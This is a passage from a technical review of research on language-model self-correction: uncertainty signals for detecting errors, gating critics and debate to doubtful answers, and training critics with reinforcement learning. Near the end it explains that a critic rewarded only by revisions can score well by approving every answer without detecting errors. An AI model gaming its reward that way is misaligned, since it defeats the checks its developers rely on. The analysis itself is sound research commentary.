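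Debate could still help on particular questions, but a system would need to identify those questions before it knew the answers. These results also come mostly from small open models, so they are weaker evidence about today's strongest ones. A stronger model might make better use of a peer's argument, but it also has fewer errors left to fix. *PACE* reports that Kim and colleagues tested 260 set-ups in which models worked together using tools, and found that collaboration helped less as the underlying model improved and lowered performance once the model alone scored above about 45%.

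Qian suggests giving the participants different information, tools or environments instead of relying on differences in how they behave. In one debate, a model changed its choice because another model pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first model had not considered. Models that start from the same prompt and similar knowledge rarely have such new points to offer each other. Qian did not test whether different information would make debates more accurate.

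## Measurement studies: do low-confidence signals find errors?

If a system could predict which answers were likely to be wrong, it could send only those to a critic or a debate. Several signals might be used for this, including the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and the confidence the model states. Most of them detect errors better than chance, but the best signal depends on the task and the model, and almost all are weak at detecting errors the model makes with high confidence.

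### How each signal works

The cheapest signal uses the token probabilities that the model computed while writing. Suppose the lighthouse sentence "Its tower stands 31 metres tall" has six tokens, and each had a probability of 0.9 except "31", which had 0.2. There are four common ways to combine them:

- The average is 0.78.
- The product, which is the probability of the whole sentence, is 0.12.
- The normalised product is the sixth root of the product, or 0.70. For T tokens it is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T).
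- The minimum is 0.2.

The plain product penalises length. A 20-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.9 also has a product of 0.12, although none of its tokens is doubtful. The normalised product corrects for this, but it dilutes a single doubtful token in a long text. If one of those 20 tokens drops to 0.2, the normalised product is still 0.83. The minimum stays at 0.2 however long the sentence is, which is why some critique loops use it to choose what to check. However, a long sentence is also more likely to contain a token that is merely an unusual choice of word. (Many papers report the mean log-probability or the perplexity. These are the logarithm and the reciprocal of the normalised product, so they rank answers in the same order.)

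Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Suppose the generator gives the tower's height ten times, and six answers say 31 metres, three say 41 and one says 28. Semantic entropy groups answers that have the same meaning, so "31 metres" and "thirty-one metres high" count as one. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, compute it from the share P of the answers in each group:

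−Σ P log P

If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one by meaning, their semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. A simpler measure is the average disagreement between pairs of answers, which is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54. This measure can also use partial similarity scores, so the answers don't have to be sorted into groups. Both measures need only the model's text, though some versions of semantic entropy also weight each answer by its probability. Both multiply the computation needed to answer a question.

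A model can also state its confidence. For example, "I am 80% sure" gives a signal of 0.8. This again requires only the model's text. A related method, P(True), uses the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether its answer is true, so it requires access to token probabilities.

The last kind of signal comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Researchers collect answers they have marked right or wrong and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results to get z, and converts z to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, with activations of 2 and −1 and weights of 0.5 and 1.5, z is −0.5 and the estimated chance that the answer is right is 38%. A real probe uses thousands of activations.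 Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so outside developers can't build a probe for a model available only through a company's website or programming interface.

### Scoring a signal

Most studies score signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 0.83.

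This score affects how much gating can achieve. In the earlier calculation, the signal flagged 300 of 1,000 answers, including 150 of the 200 errors, and accuracy rose from 80% to 83.15%. A signal that sorts answers into just those two groups has an AUROC of 0.78. If its AUROC were 0.65 and it still flagged 300 answers, it would catch only 108 of the errors. The same critic would then raise accuracy to 81.5%, about half the gain.

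Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, the gap is 20 points. If it is 60% confident in each of another 100 and gets 60 right, there is no gap. The calibration error across all 200 answers is then 10 points, or 0.10.

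A signal can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. For gating, AUROC matters more, because a developer can choose the threshold by testing the signal on questions with known answers.

### Which signals do best

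In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using the same answers for every method. The answers came from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC for five of the methods on two of these models, first Llama-3.1-8B and then Qwen3-8B.

| Signal | Question answering | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Choosing software tools |
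|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68, 0.62 | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.59, 0.57 | 0.54, 0.69 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.73, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.57 | 0.73, 0.57 | 0.67, 0.53 | 0.79, 0.67 |
| Normalised token probability | 0.76, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.55 | 0.78, 0.63 | 0.64, 0.58 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.72, 0.77 | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.69, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.79 |
| Probe on activations (SAPLMA) | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.83, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.60 | 0.93, 0.90 |

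One of three classifiers that read activations (SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM) had the highest score in 23 of the 32 combinations of eight task types and four models. But none of the three had the highest score on code for any model, and other methods that read activations did little better than chance on many tasks. On Llama-3.2-3B, MIND averaged 0.75, while another method, CCS, averaged 0.57. As a group, methods that read activations averaged slightly lower than methods that use token probabilities.

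The ranking of signals that need no training depended on both the model and the task. On question answering, token probability beat P(True) for Llama-3.1-8B, but P(True) was ten points better for Qwen3-8B. No method exceeded 0.70 on summaries for any model. Stated confidence was usually a poor choice. On Llama-3.2-3B it averaged 0.58, while three measures of agreement between samples averaged 0.68 to 0.69.

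Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly, since its inventors had reported that it outperformed rival methods. For Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.51 on mathematics, while simpler measures of agreement scored at least 0.73. This may be because solutions that reached the same answer by different steps ended up in different groups.

The lowest scores may be too high. None of the more than 500 scores in the main results is below 0.5, although some useless signals should score below that by chance. The researchers may have reversed signals that pointed the wrong way. Some of the test sets are also small. HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, has 164 problems, and the researchers held out only a fifth of each dataset for testing. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers as right or wrong, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

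### Where in the answer to look

A chatbot asked for the capital of Connecticut may write a paragraph about Hartford, but only the name determines whether the answer is right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that signals usually detect errors better when computed from only the answer tokens. On trivia questions, the minimum token score of Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.63 over the whole response and 0.75 over the answer alone. A probe's AUROC rose from 0.71 at the last token of the response to 0.85 at the answer.

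Using the whole sequence of probabilities also keeps this information. Six tokens that each have a probability of 0.70 get the same normalised product as the lighthouse sentence, where the probability drops sharply only at "31". *HALT*, by Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), can distinguish such cases. For each token, it takes 20 log-probabilities, those of the chosen token and its leading alternatives. A small neural network processes them in order and estimates whether the response contains an error.

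The researchers trained HALT on chat, summaries, question answering and descriptions of data, then tested it on these and six other kinds of task, including mathematics and code. They scored it by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for wrong and right responses. The version using Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities scored 67.0 overall, compared with 64.0 for Lettuce, a detector 30 times larger that reads the text, and 34.0 for perplexity. One of HALT's two versions led on seven of the ten kinds of task. But on code, HALT scored 47.7, while simply averaging how evenly probability was spread over the alternative tokens scored 66.7.

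The gap between HALT and perplexity is smaller than these figures suggest. Macro-F1 depends on a threshold, and the researchers used one threshold for all tasks, at which perplexity put nearly every response in the same class. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, perplexity scored 26.0 on macro-F1 and HALT scored 65.7. Their AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.71. A developer who set a separate threshold for each task might therefore lose less by using perplexity instead of HALT.

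In these tests, Llama computed probabilities for responses that other models had written. A separate critic could do the same with a generator's draft. When Shapiro and colleagues let Llama write its own answers, the results differed greatly between datasets. The table compares HALT's AUROC with scores for two other methods from an earlier paper.

| Signal | Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Summaries (XSum) |
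|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, agreement between samples | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Trained detectors also do worse on models and datasets they weren't trained on. HALT's overall score fell from 67.0 to 54.0 when the researchers applied the detector trained on Llama's probabilities to Qwen's, and random guessing would score about 51. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely beat the minimum token score on a new dataset, unless the two datasets needed similar skills, as two sets of factual questions do. The probes in *OpenHalDet* were trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on, so their high scores may overstate how well they would do in a chatbot that gets all kinds of questions.

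### Errors made with high confidence

Measures of agreement miss the errors that a model repeats every time, and Tan and colleagues found that these errors don't become rarer as models get larger. Till and colleagues suggest this is because stronger models make more plausible guesses, so they are more likely to repeat the same wrong one.

False information in the prompt can also produce confident errors. In an example from *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B began its answer with "Joe" when asked, without any context, who the president of the United States is. When the prompt claimed that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model repeated that name, and the raw score of its first token was 45.3, up from 30.6.

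They then tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on questions paired with passages that another model had rewritten to include plausible falsehoods. The false passages often made the models mostly wrong on questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage. The models' measured uncertainty tended to fall on these questions, when it should have risen. A critic that supplies false evidence could therefore cause an error that no longer shows up in token probabilities.

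Comparing the generator with other models can expose some confident errors. This is the idea behind a method from MIT, described by Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. It uses two measurements:

- Self-disagreement is 1 minus the average similarity between the generator's own answers.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between the generator's answers and those of a group of models.

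The difference between total uncertainty and self-disagreement is the extra disagreement that other models' answers add. Suppose the generator always says 31 metres, so its self-disagreement is 0. Four other models give two answers each, and two of these eight answers are 31 metres. Their average similarity to the generator's answer is 0.25, so total uncertainty is 0.75, and all of it comes from disagreement with the other models.

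The researchers used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says this simple choice worked better than more complex approaches. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, wrong answers had significantly more cross-model disagreement than right ones. A gate based on self-disagreement would send none of these answers to the critic.

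They also compared the two measures using ten answers for each, either two from each of the five models or ten from one. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA's multi-fact questions but small on school arithmetic. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even the better measure was only slightly better than chance at identifying that model's errors.

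A large gain in AUROC can bring only a modest practical gain. When the researchers discarded the fifth of the HotpotQA answers that were most uncertain, 69.2% of the rest were right if they measured uncertainty by total uncertainty, and 66.2% if they measured it by self-disagreement. The method also works less well on summaries and other tasks with many good answers, because models can disagree without any of them being wrong, and it can't detect a mistake that all the models share.

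Till and colleagues tested a similar idea by computing semantic entropy over the pooled answers of several models. They tested 586 teams of strong models with similar abilities, giving each team the same number of samples as a single model. The pooled signal's AUROC was on average 5.6% higher than the median team member's. It was only 1.8% higher than the best member's, but a developer often doesn't know in advance which member will be best.

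### What activations reveal that answers do not

A model's activations may contain evidence that an answer is wrong even when the model keeps giving it. Orgad and colleagues had models answer each question 30 times, then used a probe of the activations to pick the answer most likely to be right. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on trivia, mathematics and a test of pronouns and gender stereotypes. The gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one.

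In that group a majority vote is wrong by definition, so the large gain partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They had also trained the probe on answers from the same dataset, marked right or wrong. Still, the probe could often identify a right answer that the model rarely gave, so the activations contained some of the information needed to avoid the error.

This information is less complete for the errors a model makes most consistently. Orgad and colleagues trained other probes to classify questions by the pattern of the model's answers. Their AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying those on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half of the time.

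### Whether criticism improves the signal

A critic might be more useful for correcting a model's confidence than for correcting its answers. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models to review their reasoning for gaps and ambiguities, then revise both their answer and their stated confidence. The models did this up to five times.

On average, self-critique slightly improved calibration and AUROC on mathematics and made both worse on factual questions, where rereading gives a model no new evidence. The benefit on mathematics was inconsistent. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence barely changed (0.609 before self-critique and 0.610 after), while that of a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.480 to 0.516. On simple factual comparisons, Qwen's error rose from 0.195 to 0.238.

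Zong and colleagues then trained the models on critiques from GPT-4o. Each critique compared the model's reasoning with a reference solution and explained whether its confidence was too high or too low. The training helped more on questions that required several steps. On yes/no questions that combine several facts, Qwen's calibration error fell from 0.226 to 0.179 and the reasoning model's from 0.261 to 0.176. The training made almost no difference on the simple factual comparisons.

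On the hard mathematics problems, the models remained badly overconfident. Before training, Qwen got 38% right, and its calibration error implies an average stated confidence of about 99%. Training reduced the calibration error only to 0.588. The reasoning model's AUROC was 0.274 before training and 0.328 after, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A gate based on its stated confidence would have let mostly the wrong answers through unchecked.

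## Intervention experiments: sending the critic only to uncertain text

Confidence signals find many errors, but sending uncertain text to a critic improves it only if the critic corrects more errors than it introduces. Most experiments that limit the critic to uncertain text, a restriction called gating, report gains over leaving the text unchanged. The largest gains come from critics that can look things up. Without outside evidence, gating mainly limits the damage that criticism does, and it also skips many errors that the critic could have fixed.

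### Checking uncertain phrases during writing

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, had GPT-3.5 write articles one sentence at a time and checked each sentence before the model wrote the next. In their main example, the model writes that Rick Mahler was a Major League Baseball pitcher, born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida. The loop then takes these steps:

1. The model lists the key concepts in the sentence: "Major League Baseball", "pitcher", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".
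2. The loop scores each concept by its least probable token. The year and the birthplace turn out to be uncertain.
3. The model writes a yes/no question about each uncertain concept, such as "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?"
4. The loop searches the web, and the model answers each question from the results. It answers yes for the year and no for the birthplace.
5. The model rewrites the sentence to fit the search results, which changes the birthplace to Austin, Texas.
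6. The corrected sentence replaces the original, and the model continues the article from there.

The last step matters because one error tends to lead to more. The researchers found that a sentence was more likely to be false if an earlier sentence in the article was false.

The experiment covered 150 topics, including athletes, bands, politicians and films. Researchers checked the first five sentences of each article by hand and found hallucinations in 47.5% of those sentences without the loop and 14.5% with it.

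They also measured detection and repair separately. With web search, the critic rejected 88% of false concepts, but it also rejected 32% of true ones. When the model answered the questions from memory, it rejected only 46% of false concepts and 25% of true ones. These figures come from checking every concept. Gating could only lower the 88%.

The repair step corrected 57.6% of the sentences that the critic had rightly flagged. It made 3.1% of the wrongly flagged sentences false, although the paper's abstract says that repair introduced no new hallucinations. This rate of damage is still very low, which explains how the loop could tolerate so many false alarms. The critic flagged 86% of false sentences and 48% of true ones. Multiplying these rates by the repair figures gives a fix rate of about 50% for false sentences and a harm rate of about 1.5% for true ones.

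If those rates applied to finished articles, the share of false sentences would fall from 47.5% to about 25%. The full loop lowered it to 14.5%, and part of the difference probably comes from correcting early errors before they led to later ones.

The harm rate measures only whether a sentence is true, so it misses other damage. In an article about Harry S. Kennedy, the model wrote that he was the 35th president of the United States. The repair step changed the name to John F. Kennedy, which made the sentence true but irrelevant to the article.

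The experiment doesn't show how much gating contributed, because the researchers never ran the full loop without it. Their smaller tests are more informative about search and questioning. On 50 questions that each required several facts, GPT-3.5 got 50% wrong with worked examples, 38% wrong when it also had search results, and 26% wrong with the full loop. Search and the rest of the loop each reduced the number of wrong answers by about six. The loop also ran more searches on narrower questions, so some of its gain may have come from better evidence.

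Another test used 50 questions with false assumptions, such as why golf balls are bigger than basketballs. The researchers picked questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. Adding search results alone corrected 24% of the answers. When the model first used the search results to check each question's assumptions and rewrite the question, it answered 76% correctly. This version used no confidence signal, so the gain over search alone came from questioning the assumptions.

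These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the version of GPT-3.5 in the main experiment is long obsolete. Later work now checks text within sentences. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) describes a method that looks for suspect tokens as the model writes and revises them before the response is complete.

### Interrupting a chain of reasoning

A long solution to a math problem has few facts to look up, but a drop in the model's confidence may show where the reasoning went wrong. *Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) uses such a drop to trigger self-critique mid-solution.

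Their confidence signal depends on how sharply the model prefers one next token over the alternatives. For each position, it takes the k most probable tokens and calculates

−(1/k) Σ log p

where p is the probability of each of these tokens. Suppose k is 2. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 98% and 1%, the score is 2.31. If they have 50% each, it is 0.69. A higher score therefore means greater confidence. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reverse the ranking, so this is probably a misprint.)

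Because single tokens can score low for harmless reasons, the method averages the scores over a moving window of recent tokens.

The model first solves the problem 16 times without interruption. The method records the lowest window average in each solution and sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of these values, which is the second lowest. The model then writes 16 more solutions. When the window average in one of them falls below the threshold, the method pauses the model and gives it a reflection prompt containing the problem, the unfinished solution and instructions to find and correct the flaw. The method adds the correction to the unfinished solution, and the model continues from there.

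Zeng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. They compared four ways of responding to low confidence.

| Response to low confidence | Accuracy | Tokens used | Interrupted solutions that ended right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as normal, then vote | 70.0% | 16.7 million | not applicable |
| Discard the solution | 73.3% | 15.6 million | not applicable |
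| Rewrite from the last sentence | 76.7% | 16.5 million | 35.4% |
| Reflect, then continue | 83.3% | 18.0 million | 65.8% |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because the model gets another attempt at the same point in both, but is asked for criticism in only one. Reflection nearly doubled the share of interrupted solutions that ended with the right answer.

The gain in accuracy is much less certain. Reflection solved two more problems than rewriting and four more than an ordinary vote, and repeating the experiment could easily change the results by that much. The threshold should also catch only about two of the 16 later solutions to each problem, and changing so few is unlikely to change the final answer regularly. The paper doesn't report how often the low-confidence solutions would have reached the right answer without interruption, so the harm rate is unknown.

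### Debating only the doubtful cases

Gating can also determine which questions go to a debate. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) tested this on 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays. The task was to say whether the first statement in each pair supported the second, attacked it or did neither.

Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the probability of each label. The system accepted the most likely label if its probability was above the threshold. Otherwise, two copies of Flash each argued for one of the two most likely labels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, chose between them.

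Debating every pair improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. With a threshold of 0.70, only 332 pairs (14%) went to debate, which improved 84 predictions and worsened 48. If these results come from the same debates, debating the other 2,075 pairs, where the predictions were confident, improved 165 and worsened 188.

A split of 84 to 48 is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the researchers chose the threshold using the same pairs, which favours the gated version. The stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may also explain some of the gain. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.578 on its own, compared with 0.585 for gated debate. The researchers did not test sending it only the doubtful pairs without a debate. That test would have shown whether the arguments helped or whether a second opinion from a better model was enough.

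In *Debate Only When Necessary*, Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025) started a debate only when the first answer had a low average token probability. Three models then answered the question, read one another's answers and confidence scores, and revised their own. The researchers tested five models on MUSR, a set of 756 reasoning questions about short stories, and StrategyQA, a set of 229 questions that require unstated steps.

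Gated debate with a final vote beat a single answer in nine of the ten combinations of model and test. It beat debating every question in seven, with an average of 1.0 to 3.2 model calls per question instead of six. But debate can't explain all of the gains over a single answer. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 1.02 calls on MUSR, so only about three of the 756 questions went to debate, yet its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.8%, or about 11 questions. On StrategyQA, it debated about three questions and got five more right. Most of its improvement across the two tests must have come from another difference between the set-ups, such as the prompt for the first answer.

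In nine of the ten combinations, the gated debates also matched or beat a vote over nine samples, but that baseline may have been weak. The researchers report setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. If they did this for the vote too, its nine samples would have been almost identical.

Gating debate had mixed effects on the balance between corrections and new errors. When copies of GPT-4o-mini debated every question, 50% of the changes were corrections, and gating raised that share to 66%. In a team of three different models, gating lowered it from 69% to 53%.

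### Debates that are safe but not useful

A gate can help by finding errors that debate can fix, or by keeping right answers out of a debate that might make them wrong. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* separates these two effects. The experiment sampled three answers to each of 300 questions that required several facts, took a majority vote, and also ran a debate on every question. It grouped the questions by how much the three answers agreed. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

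| Three sampled answers | Questions | Vote was right | Wrong answers fixed by debate | Right answers spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 43% | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 16 | 2 |

Debate gave a net gain only when all three answers differed, but it fixed a similar share of the wrong answers in every group, between 25% and 28%. For Ministral-3-8B, the other model in the study, the share was between 15% and 20%. These results suggest that doubtful answers weren't much harder to repair than confident ones, which supports gating. They also show that disagreement did not identify which errors debate was good at fixing.

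When all the answers differed, debate did less damage, mainly because there were few right answers to begin with. Llama had about 12 in that group, and debate made two of them wrong. Ministral had about 18, and debate made nine of them wrong, a harm rate of about 50%. But debate also corrected 14 of Ministral's wrong answers, so the model's accuracy still rose.

Debating only when all three answers differed gave an accuracy of 45.0% for Llama and 50.7% for Ministral, compared with 43.7% and 49.0% for the better of always voting and always debating. Neither gain was statistically significant. A perfect gate, which would choose the correct answer whenever either the vote or the debate produced it, would have reached 56.0% and 58.0%.

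The gate missed most of that potential gain. Of the 47 wrong answers that debate fixed for Llama, 31 were on questions where at least two of the three samples agreed, including 17 where all three did. The gate skipped all 31. Sending every question with that much agreement to debate would have fixed them, but it would also have turned 35 right answers wrong.

Self-critique was no better at finding the wrong answers. When Llama had given the same answer three times, the researchers asked it for one reason the answer might be wrong, then asked it to keep or change the answer. It changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. The researchers note that the prompt's wording may have caused this, but a gate can't use a test that gives the same result for every answer to decide which ones to send to the critic.

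*iMAD* (2025) tries to avoid useless debates with a trained classifier. The classifier uses features of the first answer, such as hedging words, to estimate whether the answer is already right or too wrong for debate to fix. The system skips the debate in both cases.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on how often the critic corrects wrong answers (the fix rate, g) and how often it makes right answers wrong (the harm rate, h). A developer can measure both rates on questions with known answers, then use the critic only on groups of answers whose accuracy is below the break-even level, g/(g + h).

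For Llama in the three-sample experiment, debate corrected 26% of wrong answers and made 31% of right ones wrong, so it breaks even when 46% of the initial answers are right. The rule therefore predicts a loss where all three answers agree (52% right), little change where two agree (43%), and a clear gain where none do (16%). The number of right answers actually fell by one where all three agreed, fell by three where two agreed, and rose by 14 where none did.

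The rates from the experiment with GPT-3.5 and web search give a break-even level of 97%. A critic that does so little harm should check almost every sentence if accuracy is all that matters. Sending it only uncertain sentences saves searches but probably lets more errors through. A critic that relies on its own memory may be useful only if it checks just the most uncertain sentences.

Researchers often try several thresholds and keep the best, but which one is best can depend on the score they use. These are Baba and Chudziak's results for different thresholds.

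| Threshold | Pairs debated | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0% | 0.562 | 0.656 |
| 0.60 | 12% | 0.583 | 0.670 |
| 0.70 | 14% | 0.585 | 0.672 |
| 0.75 | 48% | 0.571 | 0.680 |
| Debate everything | 100% | 0.561 | 0.664 |

Macro-F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.70, while weighted F1, which gives common labels more weight, is highest at 0.75. The macro-F1 result depends heavily on the "attack" label, which counts as much as each of the other two but applies to only 42 of the pairs, so a few different predictions could change which threshold looks best.

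A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how many pairs are sent to debate. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 increased the share from 14% to 48%. Models often state their confidence in round numbers, so hundreds of predictions may have had exactly the same score. A developer who wanted to send a quarter of the pairs to debate could not have done so by adjusting this threshold.

Eo and colleagues choose between thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 by scoring each on its accuracy and the share of debates it avoids. They penalise a threshold if its accuracy falls below a statistical lower bound on the best threshold's accuracy. For example, if the best threshold gets 160 of 200 questions right, the bound is about 75%. A threshold that avoids more debates and gets 76% right isn't penalised, because the difference could be chance. They also penalise thresholds that send almost everything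 or almost nothing to debate.

Measuring uncertainty can require extra computation. Reflective Confidence, for example, needs 16 complete solutions to set its threshold. In *Statistical Scouting*, processing 10,000 questions a day would cost $13.26 with a three-sample vote and $31.94 with a debate on every question. The paper puts the gated version at $16.19, based on 3.6 model calls per question. But taking three samples for every question and running a seven-call debate for a quarter of them would average 4.75 calls per question, or about $21 a day. For Llama, the gate would then cost about 60% more than voting and raise accuracy by 4.7 points, from 40.3% to 45.0%. For Ministral, the gain over voting was only 1.7 points.

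Some systems use confidence within the debate rather than to decide whether to hold one. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that attaches each model's uncertainty to its messages, so the other models can give less weight to unreliable messages.

### Leaving out doubtful claims

A model that can identify a doubtful claim can say that it is unsure or leave the claim out instead of calling a critic. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models to do this in long answers. The model lists the claims it might make and gives each one a confidence score. It then omits every claim that scores below 0.8 and shows the score beside each remaining claim.

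It can also replace a doubtful claim with a vaguer one. In an example the researchers wrote for the model to follow, the question is about Chicago's 1886 Haymarket riot. The claim that police had killed two demonstrators the day before gets a confidence of 0.4, while the claim that they had killed several gets 0.95, and only the second appears in the answer.

During training, an automated fact-checker marked claims as true or false. Another model then raised or lowered the confidence scores to match, and the language model learned to prefer the corrected scores. A later stage rewarded true claims. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of true claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on a set of open-ended factual questions and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. An earlier method that rewarded factual answers without teaching the model to state its confidence reached 79.4% and 47.1%.

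The stage that corrected the confidence scores produced much of the improvement on biographies, raising accuracy from 49.2% to 64.7%. The two training examples in each pair for this stage made the same claims and differed only in confidence, so the model may have improved mainly by getting better at choosing what to leave out.

Omitting an uncertain claim carries a different risk from criticizing it. In the lighthouse example, a false alarm led the generator to replace a correct height with a wrong one. If the model had omitted the height, the reader would have lost a true fact but not received a false one. Losing a true fact is usually the better mistake when there is nothing to check the claim against. But omission can't correct a wrong claim, whereas a critic with a search engine sometimes can.

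Raising the threshold makes answers more accurate but less complete. On a separate test, Liu and Wang found that their model still included about as many of the relevant facts as the original model. They did not compare their method with a critique loop, so it isn't clear which better balances accuracy and completeness.

Omission, like gating, misses confident errors. On biographies, about a third of the claims the trained model kept were false, even though it had given each a confidence of at least 0.8.

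## Training experiments: critics rewarded for useful corrections

Most of the critics described so far were ordinary models following a prompt, and many of them missed errors or raised too many false alarms. Training can change how often critics make either mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and software gives each one a score called a reward, then adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely.

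Deciding what reward a critique should get is hard. People can rate critiques, as they did for OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, but that is slow and expensive. Most of the methods below instead have the generator revise its answer, then reward the critic if the revision is good.

### Learning from test results

Code suits this approach because software can check it by running it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for programming problems with a method they call CTRL. The generator is Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and it stays fixed throughout. The critic starts as a copy of it. Training then repeats these steps:

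1. The generator writes a program.
2. The critic writes eight critiques of it, each with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect.
3. The generator revises the program eight times, once for each critique.
4. Software runs the revisions on the problem's tests. A critique's reward is 1 if its revision passes them all and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The method compares each reward with the group's average and makes the better critiques more likely.

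If two of the eight revisions pass, the average reward is 0.25. The method subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, so the two successful critiques score about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

Before this stage, the critic was trained on example critiques written by a model that could see the test results. The finished critic has no access to tests. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

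| Critic | Problems solved | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Trained on examples only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Fully trained, one round | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Fully trained, five rounds | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

The paper's abstract reports relative improvements of "up to 106.1%". That figure is the rise from 7.88% to 16.24%, which means the generator still failed about five problems in six.

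One round with the trained critic had a fix rate of 5.1% of wrong programs, up from 2.5% with the untrained critic, and a harm rate of 11% of right ones, down from 23%. The harm rate was still twice the fix rate, but the loop helped because so few of the first programs were right. At those rates, a generator that solved 32% of problems on its first try would see no net gain. The rates were better on easier problems, but the gains were small. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, one round raised the share solved from 77.8% to 78.8%.

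The critic also encouraged slow programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, 16.6% of revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of first attempts. One sample critique recommends checking every possible substring with nested loops, which is simple but slow.

Five rounds of critique and revision can take eleven model calls. Xie and colleagues compared their critic with other critics and with a single attempt, but not with several independent attempts or with a generator trained directly on the same problems.

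### Telling right answers from wrong ones

CTRL's reinforcement learning stage raised the share of problems solved by 3.4 points, but the F1 score of the critic's verdicts rose only from 68.6 to 69.1. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Critique-RL* that rewarding only the revision generally does little to improve a critic's verdicts.

A critic can get the full reward with a wrong verdict, because if it calls a right answer wrong, the generator may ignore it and keep the answer. If two thirds of the first answers are right, a critic that approves every answer gets two thirds of the maximum reward without detecting any errors.

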